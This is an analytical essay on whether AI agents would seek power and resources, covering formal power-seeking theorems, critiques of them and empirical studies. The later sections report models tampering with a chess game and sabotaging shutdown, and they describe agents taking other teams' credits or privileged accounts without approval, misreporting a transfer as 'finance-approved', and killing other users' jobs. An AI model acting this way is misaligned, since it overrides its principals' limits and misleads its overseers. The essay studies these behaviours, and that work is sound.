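Now assign the rewards 10, 6, 3 and 1 to the closet and the three rooms in every possible way. There are 24 assignments. The 10 is in the closet in six of them, and in one of the rooms in the other 18. So going right is optimal in three quarters of the assignments, although the robot has no liking for halls or for freedom. With *n* rooms instead of three, the fraction is

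n / (n + 1)

With 99 rooms, going right is optimal for 99% of the assignments. This result depends on how much the robot values later rewards. A robot that cared only about its next reward would compare the closet with the hall itself, and each would be the better choice for half of the assignments.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state, they work out how well an agent could do from there under each reward function, and take the average:

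POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in *s*, because the agent can no longer change it. The fraction in front turns the total into an average reward per time step. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the closet has a power of 1/2, since the robot has to accept whatever reward is there. The hall has a power of 3/4, because that is the average value of the best of three random numbers.

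They also use the phrase "most reward functions" in a technical sense. The orbit of a reward function is the collection of all reward functions made by shuffling which states get which rewards. By their definition, an action tends to be optimal if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions strictly favour that action as strictly favour the alternative.

They proved that this holds in many environments where one action leads to a set of options that contains a copy of the other action's options, once the states are relabelled. The hall contains a copy of the closet, for instance, because any one of its rooms can stand in for the closet. Being switched off is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, so agents that maximise their average reward tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, where ghosts hunt the player through a maze, most reward functions make it optimal not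 to die straight away, even though most of them are very different from the game's real scoring system.

None of this is directly about resources. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of any other agents. The idea is plausible, since money and energy usually give their owner more options. But they also showed that gaining power can delay an agent in reaching its goal. Someone who needs a single nail would have more options after buying the hardware shop, but buying the nail is quicker. In one small environment they studied, an action that leads to a power of 3/4 is optimal for only a third of reward functions, while the alternative leads to a power of 2/3 and is optimal for the rest.

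### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the counting argument doesn't require optimal behavior, which is rare in real AI systems. It requires only that the way a system makes decisions be retargetable, meaning that changing some setting can redirect its decisions from one kind of outcome to another.

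They used a simplified Pac-Man with three outcomes: the player runs into a ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple. If the utilities are 10 for the ghost, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple, the player runs into the ghost and dies. Swapping the ghost's utility with that of either fruit makes the player eat that fruit instead. So for each setting of the utilities that leads to death, there are two that lead to survival. In general, if every setting that leads to one kind of outcome can be matched with *n* different settings that lead to another kind, and no setting is matched twice, at least *n* times as many settings lead to the second kind.

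The result doesn't require a clever decision-maker. Turner and Tadepalli included a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses the ghost only if the number is 1. This rule isn't maximising anything, but it avoids death at five of its six settings. The result doesn't apply to a rule that always chooses the ghost, because that rule can't be retargeted.

They then considered Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, an early learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards could direct it to treasure further on. They argued that Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, could probably be retargeted to many more outcomes. They speculated that better training methods will produce agents that seek power for most settings of the reward function. The same ability that lets people train an AI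 system for many useful tasks would make the theorem apply to it.

In a thesis built on this work, Turner (2022) suggested that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", because most possible goals conflict with ours. Turner later criticized the first paper's treatment of reward. Turner and Tadepalli warn that training with rewards doesn't necessarily produce an agent that tries to get reward. Rewards change the network during training, but the network may end up pursuing something else. Turner has since said that focusing on optimal policies was a mistake, and that the theorems are more informative about agents that plan using their own goals.

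Even if most reward functions favour keeping options open, an agent trained on one of them might learn a different goal, or no clear goal at all. Turner and Tadepalli thought that different rewards would probably instil different goals, but they called this speculation.

### A world with only one agent

Both groups made simplifying assumptions. Assuming a finite number of states is probably one of the least troubling, since a finite model can still be enormous. Assuming that the agent chooses optimally is stronger. The agent in the meadow example knows exactly what its machines will bring back, while a real system would have to find out, and might never think of looking. Benson-Tilsen and Soares replied that if a perfect maximiser would find a way to strip a region, a sufficiently powerful approximate maximiser would probably do the same if it could work out how. They accepted that their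 model can't determine how powerful a system would have to be.

In the model, the agent is also separate from the world it acts on. It has no body or hardware in any region, so the model can only clumsily represent the agent gaining computing power or being destroyed. Each region changes only in response to its own state and what the agent does there, so smoke from the burning meadow can't drift into the workshop. For the same reason, the model can't represent a change in climate caused in one region and felt in another.

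Neither model contains a rival, which is the most important omission for the question of competing AI systems. Benson-Tilsen and Soares could include other agents only as part of the environment, by assuming that the main agent has some way to predict how each region will respond to it. Even then, a rival in one region couldn't retaliate for what happened in another, because only the main agent's own resources pass between regions. The model also can't represent two agents that are each trying to guess what the other will do.

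The decision processes that Turner and colleagues studied have the same limitation, because any other agent, such as a ghost in Pac-Man, is part of the rules that determine what happens next. The researchers wrote that they did not yet formally understand "if, when, or why" agents that seek power tend to disempower others. Whether the threat of revenge would stop an agent depends on how likely the revenge is. In the meadow example, a 50% chance that a rival would destroy half of the 50 paperclips in revenge would cut the expected total to 37.5. Stripping the meadow would still be worthwhile, since the agent would get 30 by staying out. If the rival were certain to retaliate, the total would be 25 and the agent would do better to stay out.

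### Do the counts tell us anything about real AI systems?

Thorstad (2026) makes three objections to the theorem about power. One is that it proves the wrong thing. The argument for catastrophe requires that AI systems would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity, but the theorem is only about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. An agent that has power in Turner's sense is well placed to achieve its goals, but its goals might be to help people or save the whales. Disempowering humans could even close off options, as the philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued, because it might leave fewer agents to interact with.

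This objection is hard to answer with the theorem alone, and Turner and colleagues themselves presented the step to resources as a conjecture. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model is about resources, but it does not fill the gap, because their main theorem assumes an agent that is indifferent to a region, and the counting argument does not show that AI systems will be indifferent to the places where people live.

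Thorstad also argues that the threat would be easy to remove if it came from the number of states available to the agent. Suppose designers replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless internal states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland. The agent can move around inside Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside. By the logic of the theorem, most reward functions would then favour going to Dreamland.

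A defender might reply that all these dream states should count as one, because no sensible agent would care which sheep it was counting. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply but points out that accepting it means giving up the counting argument. If a thousand dream states can count as one, then predicting what an agent will do requires knowing what it values as well as the number of states on each side.

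A better reply is that people build AI systems to get results in the world, such as cured diseases or finished software, which a system can't deliver from inside Dreamland. If training gives an AI system goals of this kind, it has a reason to stay switched on however the states are divided up. But this reply, much like Omohundro's informal argument, depends on a claim about training and usefulness, and the theorem adds little support. Tarsney also finds limits to predicting an agent's behavior from power, since its options can't always be ranked by power without knowing something about its final goals. He thinks such predictions are stronger for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

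The third objection is that shuffled goals reveal little about an actual agent. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, robbing her, blackmailing her and murdering her. Most ways of shuffling the values of these four outcomes favour a crime. It doesn't follow that a decent person narrowly avoids becoming a criminal, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make a crime more likely, because neither a person's upbringing nor an AI's training picks values at random.

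The robot at the junction can show how much this matters. Suppose its designers want it to go into the closet, and their training gives it that goal 95% of the time. In the other 5% of cases it ends up with a random goal, which is equally likely to favour any of the final places. The chance that the robot goes right is then

0.05 × n / (n + 1)

This is 3.75% with three rooms and still just under 5% with a million. Adding rooms can never raise it above the rate at which training fails.

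But the same calculation supports a weaker version of the argument. When training fails at random and there are many rooms, the robot almost never goes into the closet by luck. Turner and colleagues similarly noted that designers try to specify good reward functions, but may find it hard to specify ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad doubts that failures would be so serious, arguing that a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

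That answer assumes that an AI system which can work out what is right will also act on it. Under the orthogonality thesis, the system might understand morality perfectly well and still have some other goal. Thorstad seems right to reply that anyone who expects this has to argue for it, because it doesn't follow from a theorem about shuffled rewards. Neither model was built to show how often the training of real systems would fail, or whether the failures would be anything like random.

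## Whether useful resources would be pursued without limit

An agent can find something useful without trying to get it, and can try to get some of it without trying to get all of it. Thorstad therefore splits instrumental convergence into three claims:

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power or resources, would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
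- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: those agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad uses money to show how much these claims differ. Thorstad has many goals that money would serve and hopes for a salary every month, but wouldn't rob a bank even if it were possible to get away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law also matter. Very few people try to gain permanent control over humanity, partly for fear of failure but also because most people find the prospect unappealing.

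Omohundro's chess robot robs banks because it values only winning games. An agent that values many things has more to lose from a ruthless plan, so a large gain in resources is less likely to be enough reason to choose it.

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about power over people, though, and transforming the Earth's surface might require less than that. People who would never rob a bank have cleared a large part of the world's forests for farmland. An AI system with scruples like Thorstad's could refuse to steal and still buy land and build on it until very little was left.

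### How bad would misaligned goals have to be?

A common argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that developers will soon deploy many misaligned AI agents, and that these agents would probably pursue power to a catastrophic degree. An AI system is misaligned if it has goals that are undesirable from a human point of view.

Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but people would have little to fear from it. The argument depends on far worse misalignment, such as a system that cares much too little about people losing control of their future, or one that cares so much about some other goal that the progress it could realistically make would outweigh any harm to them.

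Training has produced some odd goals. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, an agent was rewarded for keeping the number of dry tomatoes it could see low. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another agent learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys as well. When researchers put it in a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. A third learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then chopped down whole forests in environments with fewer trees.

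The keys are a small example of a resource becoming a final goal. They were useful only for opening chests, but the agent kept gathering them when it could have been opening chests. An agent that had learned to value computing power in this way would keep pursuing it even after it had enough for its other goals.

Thorstad points out that these were very simple systems, and that a modern language model can explain why ignoring the chests would be a mistake. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, which was already far from the best language model available. It refused to consider the plan and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad concludes that we can't just assume that a much more capable system would take its instructions so literally.

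But if the orthogonality thesis is true, a system could know what people value without being motivated by it. GPT-4o's answer is some evidence about its goals, because a system could have answered differently. Such an answer is weaker evidence if the system has a reason to hide its goals, and Thorstad accepts that a system that aimed to disempower people would gain nothing by announcing its plans.

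Another reply is that the argument may need only one dangerously acquisitive system. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about "a wide range" of agents, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, which Thorstad quotes, requires only that "some" misaligned systems seek power in high-impact ways. If each of 100 separately trained systems had a 1% chance of being dangerously acquisitive, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

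That calculation treats the systems as independent, and they might not be. A thousand copies of one model are likely to share its goals, so they are closer to one independent case than to a thousand. Also, if 99 well-behaved systems owned most of the land and power stations, they could probably contain a badly behaved hundredth of similar strength, unless it grew faster than they did.

### Choosing with random desires

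In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, called Sia, if we knew nothing about its goals. Gallow models this by drawing Sia's desires at random from all possible desires. Those desires give each complete way the world could turn out a number, its utility, and Sia chooses the option with the highest expected utility. If there are *n* options, Gallow counts one as convergent when Sia's chance of choosing it is greater than 1/*n*. This is a weak standard, since an option can meet it even if Sia would usually choose something else.

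Gallow finds that Sia tends to choose options that leave less to chance, options that preserve its present desires, and options that give it more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, surviving, improving Sia's own thinking or developing technology.

The simplest case is a one-off decision. Suppose Sia can either seize a power station or leave it alone, and history ends there. Each act leads to a different world. For every set of desires that favours the world where Sia seizes the station, another set favours the other world by the same amount. If we have no reason to think either set more likely, Sia is as likely to seize the station as to leave it alone. The station's usefulness doesn't affect these odds, because Sia never gets to use it.

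The bias against chance appears only when there are at least three options. A gamble's expected utility is an average over its possible results, so it tends to be middling, while a certain result is more often very good or very bad. With three or more options, the best one tends to be extreme, which favours certain results. Suppose one option leads to a certain outcome and each of two others is a coin toss between two further outcomes. If all five outcomes get independent random values from the same bell curve centred on zero, Sia will choose the certain outcome about 37% of the time, only slightly more than the 33% expected without the bias.

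A critic can reply that one-off decisions leave out the reason for acquiring resources, which is to be in a better position later. Suppose Sia can either go straight to one of two outcomes or first seize the power station and then choose from eight others. As with the robot at the junction, if Sia's desires are random, its preferred outcome is more likely to be in the larger set, so it will seize the station in 80% of cases.

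Gallow's bias towards later choices covers this example. But Gallow warns that having more choices isn't the same as having more resources or power, though they can overlap in particular decisions. More options take longer to think through, and having more than everyone else can lead to resentment and competition, so an agent that seized a power station might have to spend the next year guarding it.

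Counting an agent's options can miss some of the ways resources help it. A chess robot with a second computer has the same legal moves as before, but it will choose better ones. Whether this advantage creates a general bias toward acquiring resources depends on which goals we think are likely. Random desires over complete histories include a great many that no developer would try to build, such as wanting a particular power station to keep its present owner for no further reason. Systems that people train to get results in the world would more often have goals like the chess robot's.

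Gallow also argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Being a billionaire might help Gallow in many ways, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Some people answer that a superintelligence would find wealth much easier to acquire. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so we can't say that acquiring wealth would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence without assuming something about its desires.

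Gallow's point seems right for some drawbacks of acquiring resources and wrong for others. A superintelligence might hate owning things, and greater skill wouldn't make ownership more attractive to it. But most agents trying to get something done want to avoid failure and delay, and a more capable agent should fail less and finish sooner. So the drawbacks need not become small for every possible agent, but they could still become much smaller for many of the agents people might build.

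### When power predicts behaviour

Tarsney thinks there is important truth in the idea that power is a convergent instrumental goal, and tries to state it more generally than in the earlier theorems. The model is a decision tree in which the agent chooses at some points and chance decides at others, until the path reaches a final outcome. The agent gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1. Tarsney defines power in several ways and shows that each is convergent to some degree.

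No convergent instrumental goal can rank every pair of options. If one option offers everything another does plus something extra, an agent with more or less any goal has reason to prefer it, or at least no reason to avoid it. But suppose the agent has to choose between controlling a river's dams and a pharmaceutical company. The dams give it more useful power if it wants to smelt aluminium, and the company does if it wants to cure malaria. We can't say which option gives it more power until we know something about its goals, so knowing that it seeks power doesn't tell us which it will choose.

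Tarsney argues that predictions get better when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Suppose one option gives the agent a 99% chance of being able to bring about any outcome it likes. If its favourite outcome has a utility of 1, this option is worth at least 0.99, whatever the agent's goal is. Another option could be better only if it gave the agent almost exactly what it wanted. The dams and the pharmaceutical company no longer pose a problem, because an agent with near-absolute power can have both.

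This makes the thesis a better guide to a potential singleton than to one of several evenly matched AI systems. If ten systems each control a tenth of the world's industry, each will mostly face choices like the one between the dams and the company. We might expect a system in that position to want more of something, but we couldn't say what without knowing its goals. If it saw a realistic way to overpower the other nine, near-absolute power would be among its options, and its behaviour would become easier to predict.

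Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, but is sceptical of Omohundro's argument that competition and optimisation would eliminate agents that don't. Tarsney also doesn't defend the whole case for catastrophe. Tarsney is unsure whether it will be hard to train unwanted tendencies out of AI systems, and the result concerns what those tendencies would be if nobody managed to remove them.

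### Goals that might be satisfied

If the goal matters this much, designers might try to choose one that doesn't require unlimited resources. There are several kinds of such goals, and they fail in different ways.

A bounded goal, such as building one bridge, takes only limited resources, but an agent pursuing it can still come to need more in at least three ways. It may keep checking its work, as Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips does. It may want the bridge to last forever, which gives it a reason to acquire whatever would protect the bridge from floods, wars and the eventual death of the sun. And if it doesn't know how much the job will take, it may gather far more than it needs.

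A satiable goal is a bounded goal that the agent approaches by degrees, with each addition worth less than the one before. Suppose an agent runs *x* power stations and its utility is

U = 1 − 1/x

Ten stations give the agent 0.9, 20 give it 0.95, and no number can give it more than 1, but each extra station still adds something. If expanding doesn't require the agent to give up anything it values, it will keep expanding forever.

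Now suppose that each round of expansion doubles the number of stations and lowers the agent's utility by a fixed 0.01, perhaps because its designers included a penalty for disruption. Going from 10 stations to 20 adds 0.05, from 20 to 40 adds 0.025, and from 40 to 80 adds 0.0125. The next doubling would add only 0.00625, which is less than the penalty, so the agent stops at 80. An agent that gained 1 for every new station would never stop, because its gains from each round would always far exceed the 0.01 penalty.

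The stopping point also depends on how much the agent can gain from a single act. With 80 stations, it is 0.0125 short of the maximum. Suppose it then invents self-copying machines that could cover the planet with power stations, and that launching them counts as one act with the usual penalty of 0.01. The penalty that stopped it at 80 stations would no longer be enough, and it should launch the machines, because they would close nearly all of the 0.0125 gap.

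With more than 100 stations, however, the agent would be less than 0.01 short of the maximum, so no further act could be worthwhile, no matter how much it gained. A ceiling on utility and a real penalty for acting therefore firmly limit acquisition, provided the agent is already close enough to the ceiling. Designers would need to ensure that it got there by harmless means and that the penalty covered what its machines did after the launch.

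A time-limited goal concerns only what happens before a deadline. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible by midnight on Friday has no reason to start a mine that will open in ten years. A short deadline probably rules out most large projects, but it also gives the agent a reason to hurry and no reason to clean up afterward. The agent would build self-copying machines if they helped it make more paperclips in time, and it wouldn't care whether they kept running after the deadline.

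An agent with an impatient goal has no deadline, but it values results less the longer it has to wait. Gallow describes an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery shop as soon as possible. Stockpiling resources or inventing new technology would delay the milk. Impatience discourages the agent from gathering resources here because the task is quick and the agent can do it with what it already has.

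The same level of impatience might restrain an agent in today's economy but not in one that grows much faster. Suppose an agent values paperclips a year from now at 95% of paperclips today, and can either make paperclips from its steel or invest the steel in factories. If investments grow by 3% a year, waiting a year gives it 0.95 × 1.03, or about 0.98 times as much value, so it makes the paperclips now. If the factories double every year, waiting gives it 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 times as much. After ten years of reinvestment, the same steel would be worth 1.9¹⁰, or about 613 times as much, even after allowing for the agent's impatience. To make it prefer paperclips now, its designers would have to give it a goal that discounts future paperclips by more than half every year.

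A constraint on action forbids certain acts no matter what the agent would gain from them. Thorstad's refusal to rob banks is roughly of this kind. Constraints can restrict even an agent with an open-ended goal, but only in the acts they cover. An agent banned from taking property without the owner's consent could still buy land, or use sunlight or seabed minerals that nobody owns. A ban on controlling more than one megawatt of power is more direct, but the designers would still have to define control, since the agent might pay a company to run the power station for it or build a second agent without that limit.

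A combination of these limits would be harder to get around than any one of them. An agent that wanted a single bridge by next June, lost utility for every tonne of steel it used and could not hire or build other agents would have few reasons to expand and few ways to do it. But developers train modern AI systems rather than writing goals like this directly into them, and a system trained on bounded tasks could end up with an open-ended goal, as the agent that collected keys did.

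### Minsky's machine and the Riemann hypothesis

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, once speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, might take over the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. It is a good example because the goal sounds bounded. The machine would have nothing left to do once it had proved the hypothesis, but nobody knows how much computing the proof would take.

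In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI model. He released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof runs to 175,187 files and about 17 million lines (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematical library certified that the statement and the proof were correct (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

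The work took about six weeks, from a related result on 6 October to the full proof on 16 November, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Alpöge used internal Claude models, as *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) notes, but has not disclosed how much computing power they needed. In a 2026 post on the blog Grey Enlightenment, an anonymous writer who had spent $1,300 on AI subscriptions and extra usage for a smaller mathematical project guessed that the Riemann proof took at least 1,000 times as much computation. At the same prices, that would be at least $1.3 million. The true figure could be much higher, but the work evidently fitted within the resources of one company that was doing many other things.

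In a similar effort in September, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (Conover, 2026) reported that thousands of agents worked on one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account that the agents solved it about 88 hours after the first ones started, and that the Lean version took another 17 hours. The Riemann hypothesis, Minsky's problem, was on the same list and stayed open until November. So AI agents had already worked on it without success, and they did not take over the planet's resources to build computers.

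These cases show that proving the hypothesis didn't require anything like the whole Earth. They are much weaker evidence of what a machine would do if the proof were its final goal. Alpöge chose the problem and guided the early stages, although he has said that Claude far outpaced him towards the end. Anthropic owned the computers. Claude didn't need to want the proof for its own sake, and it had no free choice about how much hardware to acquire.

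An agent also has to decide what to acquire before it knows how hard the problem is. Mowshowitz reports that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had recently expected a proof in about 2035, though some of those forecasts were probably out of date. A Claude model asked about a 40-day window put the chance at 0.05%. An agent that cared only about having a proof within 40 days might believe that ten times as many computers would raise its chance of success from 0.05% to 5%. It would then have a strong reason to get them, even if the ones it already had were in fact enough.

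Finding the proof would settle most of this, but the agent could still doubt that the proof was correct. Checking the real proof took fairly modest computing resources. Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the fastest independent check took under four minutes on 64 processor threads, with about 50 gigabytes of memory. At four minutes each, a million repeats would take one such machine less than eight years. Repeating the same check wouldn't rule out a flaw in the checking program, so people also used several programs written in different languages. After that, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" and stopped. An agent that maximised its probability of being right might continue, but it would have a reason to seek another planet's resources only if it had unusual doubts and no better use for its time.

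Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, drew a more worrying lesson. He argued that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. If he is right, acquiring resources could become much easier for AI systems, whatever their goals, but how much they would want to acquire remains an open question.

People, meanwhile, did not stop at the proof. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge had released only the Lean code and held back a written paper of about 60,000 pages. Rubinstein lists a shortened proof dated 25 November, five days after the release. Mowshowitz reports that within about a week, prediction markets raised the chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to over 50%. That problem asks whether every question whose answer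 is quick to check is also quick to solve. A machine that stopped after each proof could still use a great deal of hardware if people kept giving it new problems and paying for the computers.

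## What present AI systems do with resources

An experiment from 2025 roughly parallels Omohundro's example of a chess robot. Bondarenko and colleagues set language models to play against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the stored position of the pieces in 74% of its games, and DeepSeek R1 tried in 8%. Models cheated more when the researchers told them in the prompt that they couldn't win by normal play. They found an illegitimate way to win, much as Omohundro predicted, but unlike a robot that steals a computer, they gained nothing they could have used for another goal.

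Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, discuss the chess games in *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique of research on AI "scheming" (the covert pursuit of goals that people wouldn't want). They accept the result for o3. But the experimenters also counted some unexpected moves as attempted hacks because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, and Summerfield and colleagues point out that it might just have played badly.

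### The case against the early experiments

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers thought they had taught apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results from a chimp called Nim. But when he recorded every session and counted the signs, he found that people had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right ones. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and just repeated a request for an orange.

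Summerfield and colleagues think that research on AI scheming is making some of the same mistakes, such as relying on anecdotes. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested the site and did the browsing for the model. Because the idea of hiring someone came from a human, the episode is not a clear case of resource acquisition by GPT-4.

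Experimenters also tend to lead the model towards the behaviour they are looking for. In one study, researchers told the model to achieve its goal at all costs, then gave it information suggesting that it should disable an oversight mechanism. A model that disables the mechanism may simply be following instructions. To find out, an experimenter needs a control, a version of the test that differs only in the feature that supposedly causes the behaviour.

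Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing models with a harmless cover story. If a prompt tells a model to recommend one dessert but adds that another is better, the model may waver between the two. A model told both to finish some maths problems and to shut down may waver in the same way, but only the second result sounds like a threat to humanity.

Critics also object to descriptions of what models want or believe. A language model can play many roles, and playing one convincingly doesn't show that it has the character's desires, any more than it does for an actor who plays a gangster.

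Summerfield and colleagues don't dismiss the risk. Their main criticism concerns the evidence of propensity, meaning what a system tends to do when it has a choice. One well-documented case can establish that a system is capable of something, but a few striking transcripts aren't enough to establish the second premise of the argument about resources, that capable systems will pursue them.

Schlatter and colleagues reported in 2025 that models often sabotaged attempts to shut them down during a maths task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then found that ambiguous instructions could explain much of this behaviour, as Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) recount in *Instrumental Choices*.

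*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly for instrumental goals, examining whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue them. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues think the test is narrow and mixes models' ability to pursue these goals with their tendency to do so. Hopman and colleagues (2026) used realistic scenarios, some of which gave the model a chance to acquire resources. They found low rates of scheming, but these were very sensitive to short pieces of added text encouraging the model to act on its own initiative.

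### Taking another team's credits

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to build a test that would avoid these problems. They gave ten models seven tasks like those an AI office assistant might get. In one, a team's cloud-computing budget is about to run short. The agent can scale back services or request an extension, but it could also take credits from another team without the finance department's required approval. In another, the agent has to submit a training job before a deadline and could use a more privileged account that nobody assigned to it. Other tasks offer a chance to tamper with shutdown controls or leave hidden notes for future sessions. The prompt never points out the shortcut, so the agent has to find it among the files and tools on a simulated machine.

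Each task has eight versions. In the standard one, the rules forbid the shortcut and the official route works. The others vary things like the stakes, the clarity of the rules and whether anyone is watching. In one version, the official route doesn't work. In two more, the rules permit the shortcut, but in one of these it doesn't help with the task.

Each model attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. Models took the shortcut in 86 of them (5.1%). Two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accounted for 57 of the 86. The other eight models took it in 2.2% of their runs, and two of those, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, never did. Three tasks, including the budget task, produced 73 of the cases, and the other four, including the one with the privileged account, produced 13.

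The differences between versions are more informative than the overall rate. Models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs in the standard version, and in 37 when the official route didn't work. Telling them that success was critical made no difference. When they had permission, they took a useful shortcut in about 8% of runs and a useless one in about 0.5%, as we would expect of an instrumental goal.

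In one run of the budget task, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 was still 500 credits short after the official route had failed and it had scaled back what it safely could. It took 500 credits from another team and noted that finance would sort out the transfer later. In the same position, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

GLM-5.1 took only the amount it needed. One run is weak evidence of how much models take, but the benchmark's main score doesn't provide better evidence, because it records only whether a model used the shortcut. An agent that emptied the other team's account would also have counted as a single case.

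The design addresses many of the criticisms in *Lessons from a Chimp*. It uses matched controls and scores what happened on the machine rather than the model's stated reasons. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also avoid reading motives into the results. They found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users, although some models misdescribed their actions. For example, Gemini 3 Flash called one unauthorised transfer "finance-approved". Only 11 transcripts contained a clear sign that the model had recognised a possible test, but a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour.

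The perfect scores don't show that these models never take the shortcut. A model that took it 1.8% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing 168 independent runs without doing so (0.982¹⁶⁸ ≈ 0.05). GPT-5.5's record is therefore compatible with thousands of violations in a million similar tasks. The rate in everyday use should be lower, because ordinary work seldom combines a tempting shortcut with a dead end. Anthropic also urges caution on its Alignment Science blog about comparing models in its own audits, because a model with a low rate may just be one for which the researchers haven't yet found the right scenario.

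### Several agents and one supply

All of those agents worked alone. Earlier tests, such as GovSim (Piatti et al., 2024), put groups of language models in charge of a simulated commons, a shared resource that lasts only if its users limit what they take. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that groups of agents struggle to sustain shared resources.

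GovSim scored agents on a game. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead measured how well agents served a group of users who each wanted something different. The study ran 77 scenarios in four settings, with up to five models in each. Sometimes a single agent served everyone, and sometimes each user had a separate agent. In some teams, the separate agents could message each other.

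In the setting closest to the argument about resources, four to sixteen researchers in a laboratory share a computing budget overnight, and each gives an agent a queue of jobs. In one scenario the jobs need 288 million tokens, the small units of text that language models produce, but the budget allows only 100 million. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent achieved on average 64% of the highest possible value. Teams that could exchange messages achieved 30%, and teams that could not achieved 7%.

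Many agents did nothing, so greed doesn't seem to have been the main problem. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. Lower scores in larger teams were also associated with spending on jobs that never finished.

GPT and Qwen agents killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. The score counts the total value of finished work, so a team can score well even if some users' jobs are killed.

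Teams also did worse than single agents in the other settings. Four programmers wanted their code fixed and merged before a release, but had to share one or two testing machines. Opus 5 teams delivered 81% of the best possible value, compared with 92% for a single agent. At a fully booked clinic, the task was to fit in urgent patients and rebook anyone they displaced. Opus 5 teams managed this in 70.5% of cases, compared with 84.3% for a single agent. In the last setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. A single agent honoured a user's special request about twice as often as a team did. Team members had usually forwarded the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before the message arrived.

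Simple changes improved the results. At the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on what it heard from other callers and make the booking before the call ended. The Opus 5 teams' success rate rose to 95.3%, well above the single agent's. A lead agent improved results with the computing budget. The failures look more like poor teamwork than a struggle for resources, because better instructions probably wouldn't have helped so much if the agents had been competing over who should get what.

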